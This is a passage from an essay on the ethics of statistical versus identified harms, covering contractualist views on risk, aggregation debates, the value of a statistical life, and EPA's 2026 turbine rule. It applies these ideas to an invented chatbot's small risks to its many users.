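Suikkanen proposes a compromise that keeps the ex post view but lets people complain about the risks they faced as well as the harm they suffered. If someone plays Russian roulette with your life, you have a complaint even if the gun doesn't fire. A child who gets the disabling vaccine can therefore complain about both having a paralyzed leg and having been certain to get one. A child who dies after getting the random vaccine can complain about dying and about having faced a 0.1% risk of death. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the disabled child has the stronger complaint overall, and the government should choose the random vaccine.

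This seems to count the paralyzed leg twice, once as a harm and once as a risk. Suikkanen also doesn't specify how much weight risk should have, and argues that some version of his view will fit whatever the right answers turn out to be. That protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means the view offers little guidance to anyone who doesn't already know the right answers.

Suikkanen has a more practical argument for rescuing Gareth. People assure one another that they will help in an emergency, and leaving Gareth to die would break that assurance to him, but not to the miners who die in later accidents. This reason to help a person in urgent danger doesn't depend on how probable anyone's death is. A chatbot user who asks for urgent help could have a similar claim, particularly if the company has led users to expect it.

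### Ignorance and chance

The probabilities in these examples can mean two things. Sometimes it is already settled who will die, and we just don't know who it is. Sometimes it is still a matter of chance. Steuwer explores the difference with a series of cases, the first three of which come from Otsuka. A government must stop a comet that carries a deadly pathogen. It can do this in a way that costs a Florida man, Bob Johnson, his leg, or in a way that gives each of 40 million Californians a one-in-40-million risk of death. The risk to the Californians takes one of four forms:

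- Dust: a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition.
- Wheel: a truly random roulette wheel will choose one Californian to die.
- Guns: each Californian has a gun pointed at them, which has an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing.
- Gas: there is a one-in-40-million chance that a gas will become toxic and kill all the Californians.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case. Otsuka thinks the government should sacrifice Bob's leg in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer agrees about Dust, because one particular Californian is doomed from the start and has a complaint against certain death, whether or not anyone knows who they are. In Wheel, nobody is doomed. Each Californian really does have an excellent chance of surviving, and the one who dies is unlucky. Steuwer therefore thinks that contractualists should discount a harm when it is really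 a matter of chance, but not when we just don't know who the victim is.

Steuwer supports this with the example of a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, but the doctor doesn't know who has which. She knows that any treatment that favors one disease will help one patient at the other's expense, even though she could say that their interests are the same because each has a 50% chance of having either disease. The same reasoning would protect the person in Rüger's weak box, whether or not the glass is opaque.

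Gas creates a problem for the ex post view. If we discount complaints by the one-in-40-million chance that anyone will die, each Californian has only a trivial complaint. Bob's leg would then take priority, although the expected number of deaths is the same as in Wheel. To treat the two cases alike, ex post contractualists would have to add up millions of tiny complaints, and it would be hard to explain why the World Cup viewers' complaints couldn't also be added up to outweigh Jones's.

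Steuwer's own view also has a drawback, which is that it can put saving Bob's leg before saving ten lives. If the wheel killed ten Californians, each Californian would still face only a one-in-four-million risk, so Bob's claim would be stronger. Steuwer defends this result but accepts that enough statistical deaths could override contractualist reasoning, and Frick makes a similar concession.

Steuwer simplifies a case from Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) in which either choice saves one life. You can go north and save one person, or go south and toss a truly random coin to decide which of two people to save. If you go north, neither person in the south can say that you would have saved them, because there is no fact about how the coin would have landed.

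A strict ex ante comparison favors going north, since the person there would lose a guaranteed rescue, while the two people in the south would each lose only a 50% chance of rescue. Steuwer thinks you should go south, because a 50% chance of life is serious enough for the two claims to be added together and because going south distributes the chances more fairly. On this account, a person whose identity is still undecided sometimes takes priority over a person we can already identify.

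A hidden flaw in deployed software is mainly a case of ignorance. Suppose that from the day of its release, the invented chatbot always recommends a fatal dose to people who take a rare combination of medicines. Users who take those medicines and will ask about the dose and follow the advice are in much the same position as the Californian in Dust. The company doesn't know who they are, but it could find the flaw by testing.

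If the chatbot instead gives a dangerous answer once in a billion replies because it chooses its words partly at random, nobody is doomed in advance. Computers usually produce random numbers with a fixed formula, so one might object that the outcome is never really open. Steuwer answers a similar worry about coin tosses by arguing that physics may determine how a coin lands, but nobody can choose the exact force of the toss, so the result is still a matter of chance for the purposes of human decisions.

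Many real flaws combine the two, because the error is already in the software but an unpredictable event in a user's life triggers it. Steuwer's distinction is less useful if the company doesn't know whether a fatal flaw exists. Either some users are doomed or none are, and the company still has to decide how much weight to give the possibility that some are.

### People who may not exist

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that two risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ morally even on the ex post view. In the paper's example, you must either fire at someone with a revolver that has a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, the probability of killing someone is one in six. But if you fire the gun and the box turns out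 to be empty, you have endangered a real person for the sake of nobody, whereas you can justify destroying the box whether or not someone was inside. Zameska concludes that you should destroy the box.

One limited defense of favoring identified victims is that we know they exist, even if we don't know who they are. This gives little reason to favor a known chatbot user over the chatbot's other current users, since they all exist too. It might give a reason to favor that user over future users, some of whom may never be born.

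The argument becomes harder to accept if the box has a one-in-six chance of containing 100 people. Destroying it would kill about 17 people on average, compared with one-sixth of a person for the gun, yet Zameska's reasoning still seems to favor destroying it. Zameska replies that contractualists have this kind of trouble with numbers even when no risk is involved, but grants that the example could count against contractualism itself.

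### A middle position

Francis tries to keep individual claims without neglecting statistical deaths. Suppose you can save either one person in California from certain death or 800 New Yorkers who will otherwise die, chosen by lottery from eight million. On the standard ex ante view, you should save the Californian, because each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of death and so a claim too weak to count against certain death. Francis thinks this conclusion is clearly wrong.

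He starts from partial aggregation, the view that harms may be added up against a grave harm only if each is serious enough in comparison. On his proposal, whether a claim is serious enough depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, and the weight it adds depends on its probability. Each New Yorker is at risk of death, so each claim counts, with one ten-thousandth of the weight of certain death. Together they have the weight of 800 deaths:

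8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800

The result would be the same if all eight million New Yorkers instead faced a one-in-10,000 chance of dying together. The strength of each person's claim doesn't depend on how many others share the risk, so Francis avoids the objection he raises with Bill's lottery.

His view has an awkward consequence of its own. If one random Californian will die, everyone in a large enough state will get a migraine, and only one of these harms can be prevented, his view requires preventing the migraines, because no individual Californian's risk of death is high enough to exclude the migraines from the comparison. If we knew who was going to die, his view would put saving that person first.

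Francis defends this with the example of screens on airplanes. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. The benefit to each passenger is trivial, but it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. If making them were certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. The example shows that many people see a difference, though they may just find it easier to ignore deaths from pollution.

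Suppose the operator of the invented chatbot must again choose between sending a crisis team that would save one known user tonight and changing the model in a way that would prevent about ten deaths among its 100 million users. On the ex ante view, the known user's claim is ten million times as strong as anyone else's, because the change would reduce each person's risk by only one in ten million. She would still come first if the change prevented all 100 deaths. On the ex post view, the operator should change the model, because several other users are almost certain to die without the change and each has as strong a complaint as she does. The two views also differ on whether to offer the chatbot. An ex ante contractualist can accept it if its benefit to each user is worth a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. An ex post contractualist would have to object to it because about 100 people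 will die, unless going without the chatbot would harm someone else just as much.

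## Whether many tiny harms can outweigh a grave one

If the invented chatbot's users have 40 years left to live on average, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens each user's life expectancy by about 21 minutes, because 40 years is about 21 million minutes. A second imaginary chatbot kills nobody but gives wrong answers that waste 21 minutes of each user's time every year. If each chatbot has 100 million users, each group of users loses a total of about 4,000 years annually.

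The first chatbot takes about 40 years from each of 100 people, while the second never takes more than 21 minutes from anyone. Francis lets small risks of death count against a certain death because such a risk can leave someone dead. A small, certain harm never does, so the case against the second chatbot depends on whether small losses to different people can be added together.

There are three main answers. Under full aggregation, harms to different people always add up, so enough small ones outweigh any grave one. Under no aggregation, they never add up. Under partial aggregation, they add up against a grave harm only if each is serious enough compared with it.

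### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One, David, needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone a 50% chance, and would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

Taurek's argument starts from a version of the case in which David owns the drug. Taurek thinks David may use it to save himself. If someone told David that five deaths were worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, just as David would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek makes the same point about minor pains, writing that "suffering is not additive in this way" because many people's slight headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

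Taurek moves from what David may do to what a stranger may do on David's behalf. By the same step, if you may keep your arm instead of saving someone's life, a bystander may also save your arm and let the other person die. Taurek accepts this odd result. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects it, arguing that when we could help either stranger without sacrificing anything ourselves, we ought to save lives rather than limbs. A permission to favor yourself need not extend to a third party with no stake in the outcome, and unless it does, David's right to his own drug doesn't show that a hospital may flip a coin.

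### Jones and the viewers

Scanlon's case of Jones in the transmitter room avoids this problem because it requires us to help the person who would suffer most. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes the original passage, which adds that Jones's injury won't get worse if we wait and that the match won't be over for an hour. The choice is therefore between an hour of extreme pain for one man and 15 minutes of missed football for everyone else. A billion viewers would together miss about 28,500 years of football, but none would miss more than 15 minutes.

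Bertram doubts that most people share the conviction the broadcast example appeals to. Even for those who would stop the broadcast at once, a strict ban on adding up harms to different people goes too far. Francis imagines a choice between preventing one person from breaking both legs and preventing a million people from each breaking their left leg. Someone who only compares one person's harm with another's has to help the one person rather than the million.

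Small harms can also add up within one life, and a contractualist can count that total without adding harms across people. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, takes up Parfit's example of acts of pollution that each shorten other people's lives by less than a minute. If 10,000 acts a year each took a full minute from the same person, that person would lose almost a week of life every year and could complain about the whole week. Similarly, a user who loses 21 minutes a year to one product has little to complain about, but a user who loses that much to each of a hundred products loses 35 hours a year.

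### From headaches to death in small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues for full aggregation with a chain of comparisons. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it is surely better for one person to sprain an ankle than for billions of people to have headaches. Likewise, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then one death is better than some enormous number of headaches.

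Someone who rejects this conclusion can deny a step in the argument, perhaps by claiming that death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross asks whether anyone could honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. They could also deny that "better than" is transitive, but he thinks that is far less plausible than the conclusion.

The chain doesn't determine how many headaches equal a death. If there are six steps and each harm equals ten of the next smaller kind, a million headaches equal a death. With ten steps and a ratio of 100 to one, the number is 10²⁰, more than ten billion times the number of people alive. A supporter of full aggregation could therefore believe that headaches can outweigh a death in principle and never encounter a case where they do.

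Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross doesn't think it matters that nobody knows which people the higher limit kills. He imagines that accidents have killed almost everyone in New York City and that the governor wants the few survivors dead. He argues that dropping a hydrogen bomb on them without knowing who they are would be just as wrong as writing down their names first and then killing them.

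This shows that not knowing a victim's name is no excuse. But the survivors are certain to die in both versions, while a driver faces a small risk and gets to travel faster. An ex ante contractualist can therefore accept the higher speed limit without agreeing that headaches can outweigh a death.

A later argument, in Norcross (1998), *Great harms from small benefits grow*, connects small risks to small harms through two comparisons:

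1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since that risk would kill five people on average.
2. It is better that five million people each run this risk than that they each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

Suppose one death is better than five million people each facing a small risk of death, and facing that risk is better than having a day-long headache. If "better than" is transitive, one death is then better than five million day-long headaches. The second comparison seems right to anyone who would drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller. Ex ante contractualists can reject the first if they know who the one person is, for the same reason that they would rescue the trapped miner. Those who count statistical deaths in full find the argument much harder to escape. Francis, who does give those deaths weight, accepts that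 partial aggregation leads to circular preferences.

### Counting only relevant claims

Most people who think about such cases seem to want a middle position. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents were asked whether any number of people with paraplegia, or with a mild headache for a day, could take priority over saving one young adult's life.

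| View | Can enough cases of paraplegia take priority? | Can enough headaches? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Partial aggregation | Yes | No | 64% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31% |

Voorhoeve warns that the sample represents neither the public nor, probably, philosophers in general.

He defends partial aggregation with a test of which claims are relevant. If you could use your own resources either to avoid becoming paraplegic or to cure a stranger's fatal illness, you would be allowed to put yourself first. Claims to be spared paraplegia therefore count against a death, and enough of them can outweigh it. But you would not be allowed to let a stranger die to spare yourself a headache, so claims to be spared headaches don't count when a life is at stake, however many people have them.

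The test gives the answers most respondents wanted, but it requires a cutoff somewhere in Norcross's chain. If losing a finger is the smallest harm that counts against a death, enough lost fingers can outweigh a death, but no number of lost fingertips can.

Another objection is that health systems spend money on minor ailments while some patients die for lack of treatment. Voorhoeve replies that a cold sometimes leads to a life-threatening lung infection, so treating colds in a large population prevents some grave harms. He also points to Oregon in 1990, when officials ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged, as one would expect if most people rejected full aggregation.

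### How the list of options changes the answer

The most serious charge against partial aggregation is that it makes choices inconsistent, because an option you won't choose can change which of the others you should choose. In Voorhoeve's example, losing a finger counts against paraplegia but not against death. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia. If you can only either prevent the paraplegia or save the fingers, you should save the fingers. If you could instead save the dying person, the fingers no longer count, and you should prevent the paraplegia.

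Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You have a spare room and may decline to give it to an asylum seeker, because sharing your home for months is a large sacrifice. Then an old friend, whom you once promised a long stay, asks to use it. Because of your friend's request, you are no longer allowed to live alone, but you may take in the asylum seeker instead of your friend. In the same way, Voorhoeve says, respect for the dying person rules out saving fingers.

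The comparison shows that an unchosen option can reasonably matter. But when we compare the options two at a time, fingers still beat paraplegia, paraplegia beats death and death beats fingers, so the circle remains. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems the circle causes.

Another problem arises when a group contains people with very different claims, as any large group of chatbot users would. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, argues that the results are unacceptable whether we compare a minor claim with the strongest claim in either group or only with the strongest claim on the opposing side. Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends partial aggregation against a related objection by Joe Horton. In Hart's example, four lost limbs are as bad as a death, four lost fingers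 are as bad as one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers don't count against a death.

| Choice | Whom to treat |
|---|---|
| One dying person, or five people losing a limb | The five |
| 100 people facing paraplegia, or 1,000 losing a finger | The 1,000 |
| Both of the first groups, or both of the second | The dying person and the 100 |

When a hospital merges its wards, two groups that had been losing become the winners. Hart thinks any form of partial aggregation will sometimes produce this kind of reversal, but that it is no worse than a football team of better players losing to a team whose members play well together. Similarly, a dying person's claim changes how much other people's claims matter.

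That may explain the reversal, but an official could still change who gets help by deciding whether to treat two choices as one, even though every patient's condition stayed the same. Full aggregation avoids this problem, but it allows enough headaches to outweigh a life.

### Contributions nobody can feel

In the cases so far, each person's loss has been small but real. A separate puzzle arises when many people together cause a serious harm, but none of them seems to make any difference. Parfit's best-known example, which McMahan (2021) restates, involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the first version, each torturer gives a single victim a long series of imperceptible shocks, which together cause great suffering. In the second, each torturer presses a button that gives every victim one imperceptible shock. The victims suffer just as much, yet each of these "Harmless Torturers"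 can say that nobody felt what he did.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, opens with an easier story, about a factory owner whose poisonous waste kills a girl downstream. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can condemn the owner because the girl would otherwise have lived. For harms with many contributors, Kagan appeals to expected value. The blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains his reasoning with the purchase of a chicken. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order:

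1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, buying one chicken leads to the death of one chicken, just as if the shop had ordered them singly.

Kagan thinks that imperceptible contributions must work in much the same way. If no shock ever changed how a victim felt, the victim would feel the same after a thousand shocks as after none. Some of the shocks must therefore make a difference. Suppose that pain increases in ten equal steps, one after every hundred shocks. A torturer who doesn't know how many others have pressed their buttons has a 1-in-100 chance of triggering a step, which would add a tenth of the full agony for each of the thousand victims:

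1/100 × 1/10 × 1,000 victims = 1

The expected result is the same as torturing one person fully, which is what each torturer did in the first version.

According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that such calculations leave each person with either a tiny chance of mattering or a chance of making only a tiny difference. She also draws on Mark Budolfson's point that supply chains have buffers. If a shop usually throws away some unsold chickens, one purchase may have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing an order of 25, so the expected effect is 0.025 chickens instead of one.

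*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies to Nefsky that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. This is right about the average contribution, since if a thousand shocks cause a certain amount of pain, the average shock causes a thousandth of it. But a contributor who knows the total is nowhere near a threshold can't assume their own contribution is average.

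An operator whose chatbot slightly harms 100 million people can't claim that its contribution is too small to matter, because it is responsible for the total harm. The puzzle matters more when dozens of companies each add a little to the same harm. Here Scanlon offers a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's individual effect. If people need a shared rule to prevent a serious harm and a fair one exists, it is wrong to break it. If no such rule exists yet, each contributor should help establish one as well as behave well on its own.

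### Rose's prevention paradox

Public health officials often ask many people to accept a small burden to prevent grave harm to a few. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Suppose that 10,000 people have a 2% risk of a heart attack and 990,000 have a 0.1% risk:

High-risk group: 10,000 × 2% = 200 heart attacks

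Low-risk group: 990,000 × 0.1% = 990 heart attacks

A treatment that halved the risk in the high-risk group would prevent 100 heart attacks. A change in everyone's diet that cut each person's risk by a tenth would prevent 119, but a person at low risk would gain only a one-in-10,000 chance of avoiding one. Most people would therefore change their daily diet without benefiting. John describes this as a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

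The paradox depends on the numbers. If the high-risk group had a 20% risk, it would have 2,000 heart attacks, and halving its risk would do far more good than the change in diet. An AI company faces an equivalent choice between strong protection for users it has flagged as vulnerable and a slight improvement for everyone. It can't tell which would prevent more harm without knowing how many cases of harm occur among users it never flagged.

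### Lost minutes and slightly changed minds

The 21 minutes that the second chatbot wastes per user add up to 4,000 years, the same total as 100 deaths that each shorten a life by 40 years. A supporter of full aggregation need not treat the two as equally bad, since a person who wastes a minute on a wrong answer is still alive during that minute. If a wasted minute were a tenth as bad as a lost minute of life, the wrong answers would be as bad as about ten deaths. Under partial aggregation, they would not outweigh even one death. The operator would still have good reason to correct them if doing so did not hinder efforts to prevent deaths.

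The figure of 21 minutes could also be an average of very unequal losses. If 210,000 users each lost 10,000 minutes and everyone else lost none, the average would be the same. These users would each lose about four working weeks, perhaps because the chatbot misread a visa rule or gave them the wrong deadline. Some might lose a job as a result, and a lost job is much closer to the kind of claim that counts against a grave harm. To distinguish the two situations, the operator would have to know whether errors repeatedly affect the same people, and whether those people notice the errors before acting on them.

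A slight change in belief can become serious in a similar way. Suppose that distrust of other people follows a bell curve among the 100 million users, and that those more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, about 620,000 people, cut themselves off from friends and family. If the chatbot makes everyone more distrustful by a tenth of a standard deviation, which few would notice, the number rises to about 820,000. The change is trivial for most users, but about 200,000 more people become isolated. If the effect wears off within days, or if vulnerable users are less easily influenced than others, the increase could be much smaller.

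In an election, the threshold is the winning margin. If a chatbot leads 0.5% of 20 million voters to switch from one candidate to the other, 100,000 people change their vote and the margin changes by 200,000. That reverses the result if the first candidate would otherwise have won by 150,000 votes, but not if they would have won by two million. If equal numbers switch in each direction, the margin doesn't change. Several chatbots with the same slant could together reverse a result that none could have reversed alone.

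## Putting a price on statistical deaths

Suppose each of 100,000 people faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and would pay $117 to remove it. Together they would pay $11.7 million, and on average this would prevent one death. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL):

VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $117 ÷ (1/100,000) = $11.7 million

Each person in this example has decided only what a small improvement in safety is worth, not what a life is worth. The value of a statistical life (VSL) adds up 100,000 such decisions to give an amount per death prevented. Someone who would pay $117 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $11.7 million.

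### Where the numbers come from

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from people's choices and their answers to surveys. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that safety matters in many private decisions, including which job to take and which products to buy. If one of two otherwise identical jobs carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,200 more per year, the workers who take it are accepting $12 million per expected death. In practice, risky jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, and workers may not know the risk or may have no better offer.

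Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people what they would pay for a smaller risk. But people often offer about the same amount for a small reduction as for one twice as large. If they would pay $117 to remove either a 1-in-100,000 risk or a 2-in-100,000 risk, the VSL is $11.7 million based on the first risk and $5.85 million based on the second.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $12.8 million in 2022 dollars. This is the average from 26 wage and survey studies published between 1974 and 1991, adjusted for later inflation and income growth. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated, gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025. The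 department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the whole increase comes from higher prices and incomes.

British officials use much lower values. The Department for Transport has in recent years valued a prevented road death at roughly £2 million. The Treasury values a year of life in full health at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices. Counting years instead of deaths makes the value of saving someone depend on their age. Before discounting, saving someone with 40 healthy years left is worth £2.8 million, compared with £350,000 for someone with five.

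American agencies usually apply the same value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, up to about $26 million, but it withdrew that policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

For the invented chatbot, whose 100 million users each run a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, these values give the following costs:

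| Value per death | Cost of 100 deaths a year | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| $11.7 million (the example above) | $1.17 billion | $11.70 |
| $12.8 million (EPA, 2022 dollars) | $1.28 billion | $12.80 |
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation, 2025) | $1.42 billion | $14.20 |
| £2 million (Britain, approximate) | £200 million | £2 |

At $11.7 million per death, a safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth buying if it cost less than $11.70 per user per year.

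### Unnamed victims count in full

The calculation adds $11.7 million for each of the 100 deaths without requiring anyone to identify who died. The amount is the same whether the family knows the cause or nobody ever suspects the chatbot. This makes the value of a statistical life (VSL) unusually well suited to counting statistical victims, who don't meet the inclusion criteria of most incident databases.

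If preventing one death is worth $11.7 million, then the operator's crisis team is worth $11.7 million because it would save one known user, and the change to the model is worth $117 million because it would prevent about ten deaths. An ex ante contractualist, who never adds up different people's risks, would still save the known user.

Economists could object that the VSL applies only to small changes in risk. A person about to die would usually pay everything she has to survive, and strangers might add more, as they did for Jessica McClure, so the $11.7 million figure doesn't measure how much people would pay for a rescue. The operator can still use it to estimate how much safety the same money could buy for everybody else.

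Pricing harms in dollars also commits an analyst to full aggregation. If an hour of a user's time is worth $20 (an invented figure), a chatbot that wastes 35 minutes of each user's time per year costs about as much as one that kills 100 people. Most respondents to Voorhoeve's survey, who denied that any number of headaches could outweigh a death, would presumably reject that equivalence. An analyst could report deaths and lost time separately, but would then need another way to decide between them.

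### What the price leaves out

A worker who takes a dangerous job is paid extra for the risk, and a chatbot user has the use of the chatbot. People who live 150 km downwind of the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, receive nothing for the risk and never agreed to it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the same in all these cases. People also tend to demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one, so the price depends on which of these amounts is used.

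Income also affects how much people will pay to reduce a risk. A poor resident might pay only $40 for the same reduction that is worth $300 to a rich one. An agency that uses a single average avoids declaring that poor people's deaths matter less. But if it then makes every resident pay $117 for the improvement, the poor resident pays almost three times what it is worth to them. The $1.17 billion total also doesn't show who dies, since it would be the same whether the chatbot's victims came from every part of society or were all among the 150,000 users it had flagged as suicidal.

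Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out rights. If the chatbot gives its users benefits worth $2 billion a year and the 100 deaths are valued at $1.17 billion, it passes the test by $830 million, even though nobody has to compensate the families. The result is the same if the company knew about the fatal flaw and hid it. The analysis does favor fixing the flaw if the repair is cheap, since that would produce a larger surplus than leaving it alone. But someone who thinks users have a right not to be deceived about a deadly product would object even if the repair cost more than $1.17 billion.

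Some effects have no price because nobody has worked out how to estimate one. Economists use the value of a statistical life for deaths and have values for many injuries and illnesses, but they have no accepted price for an election result changed by chatbots or a gradual loss of trust between neighbors. Whether these methods can be extended to human extinction is a separate dispute.

### The health cost of powering AI

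Economists can apply the value of a statistical life more easily to air pollution than to any other AI-related harm. At the EPA's $12.8 million per death, Qiang and colleagues' two estimates for the Southaven turbines, 4.4 and 8.5 deaths a year, come to about $56 million and $109 million a year.

National estimates are much larger and less certain. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Han, Wu and colleagues, originally estimated that the health burden of all US data centers could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030, the price of about 1,500 deaths. This forecast depends on how fast data centers grow, where companies build them and what generates their electricity.

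It is hard to tell how much of this electricity comes from gas turbines. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) summarizes a 2020 national inventory of 4,365 turbines, of which only five, at three sites, belonged to companies in computing and data processing. But the inventory predates the AI boom, and data centers also buy power from the grid, for which utilities ran most of the other turbines. The US Energy Information Administration projects more than 200 gigawatts of new turbine capacity by 2050 for all uses. EPA's own forecast assumes that companies will keep building turbines at the 2020–2024 rate, and EPA acknowledges that this may miss the recent rise in demand from data centers.

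### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

On January 12, 2026, EPA released a rule that limits nitrogen oxides from new stationary combustion turbines, the kind used in Southaven. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, both of which can kill people. For decades EPA had put a dollar value on the illnesses and deaths that such rules would prevent. This time it estimated the change in emissions but not the dollar value of the health effects, and it announced that it would stop pricing the benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone.

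EPA had proposed a stricter rule in November 2024. The two analyses aren't perfectly comparable, since they use different discount rates and price levels, but they show what disappeared:

| Effect, 2025–2032 | 2024 proposal | 2026 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' costs | $166 million | Net saving of $34–87 million |
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 2,659 tons less | 15–296 tons less |
| Health benefit of the cut | $200 million or $670 million | Not priced |
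| Harm from extra ammonia and carbon dioxide | $88 million or $169 million | Not priced |
| Net benefit | −$59 million or $340 million | No total that includes health |

The 2024 analysis gives two figures for each health effect because it uses different studies of how pollution affects death rates. Avoided deaths made up 98% of the benefit from fine particles and 95% of the benefit from ozone. At EPA's value of a statistical life, the $200 million and $670 million correspond very roughly to 15 and 50 deaths. On the lower estimate, the proposal's harms would have outweighed its benefits.

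EPA's stated reason for its decision was that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision." In 2024 it had no time for full air-quality modeling, so it multiplied tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton. A ton emitted upwind of a city harms more people than one emitted in a desert, and nobody knew where companies would build the new turbines. EPA also questions whether small improvements bring much benefit where the air already meets national standards. It plans to resume pricing when it is confident enough in its models.

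Some of this criticism is fair. In 2024 EPA had no benefit-per-ton figure for turbines, so it used the one for industrial boilers. Its two estimates of the ozone benefit, $43 million and $360 million, differed more than eightfold. But EPA also had evidence about the size of the errors. It reported that year that an outside test had compared the shortcut for fine particles with full modeling in five scenarios. The two methods' results were within 30% of each other in four scenarios and within 60% in the fifth, although such shortcuts generally worked less well for nitrogen oxides.

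EPA priced the costs despite uncertainty. It didn't know how many companies would build a new type of large, efficient turbine, so it assumed two to four every five years and reported the savings as a range. It could have done the same for health, but it chose to give no monetary estimate, even though it had criticized its earlier analyses for giving single estimates "instead of just ranges."

Critics argue that an unpriced benefit tends to count as zero in the final total. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, called the use of a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented," according to Newsday. The agency rejects this description and told reporters, "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," according to The Republic. The executive order that governs federal cost-benefit analysis does tell agencies to consider effects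 that are hard to quantify.

EPA has left some benefits unpriced before. In GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush, notes that some rules on hazardous air pollutants describe health benefits without giving a dollar value. But he adds that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to price both costs and benefits. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, calls EPA's claims about the old methods unsubstantiated in its rebuttal, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

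The effect of leaving out the price is clearest for the large, efficient turbines. The new rule lets them emit more nitrogen oxides than before if they run at most 45% of the time. On EPA's assumptions, each one burns about $1.9 million less gas a year than the turbine it replaces and emits about 117 more tons of nitrogen oxides. The 2024 analysis valued a cut of 2,659 tons in 2032 at $67 million or $230 million, which is about $25,000 or $87,000 a ton. At those values, the extra pollution from one turbine would cost:

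117 tons × $25,000 = about $3 million a year

117 tons × $87,000 = about $10 million a year

Either amount is more than the fuel saving. But burning less gas also avoids about 29,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, and if each ton avoided is worth $200, the total saving rises to nearly $8 million. The looser limit would then be worthwhile on the lower health estimate but not on the higher one. EPA's 2026 analysis mentions the extra pollution as a disadvantage but doesn't show that the decision might depend on how many people the pollution kills.

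Other parts of the rule are stricter, and EPA expects them to offset some or all of this increase. EPA's annual figures imply that the whole rule could cut total emissions through 2032 by about 765 tons or raise them by about 220, compared with leaving the old limits in place. The rule may therefore increase or reduce the total number of deaths over those years.

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) also creates a separate class for temporary turbines. This is relevant to data centers because Qiang and colleagues describe the turbines in Southaven as temporary. A medium-sized temporary turbine that burns natural gas may emit up to 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides, while a permanent one that runs more than 45% of the time is limited to 15. The rule applies only to turbines whose construction, modification or reconstruction began after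 December 13, 2024.

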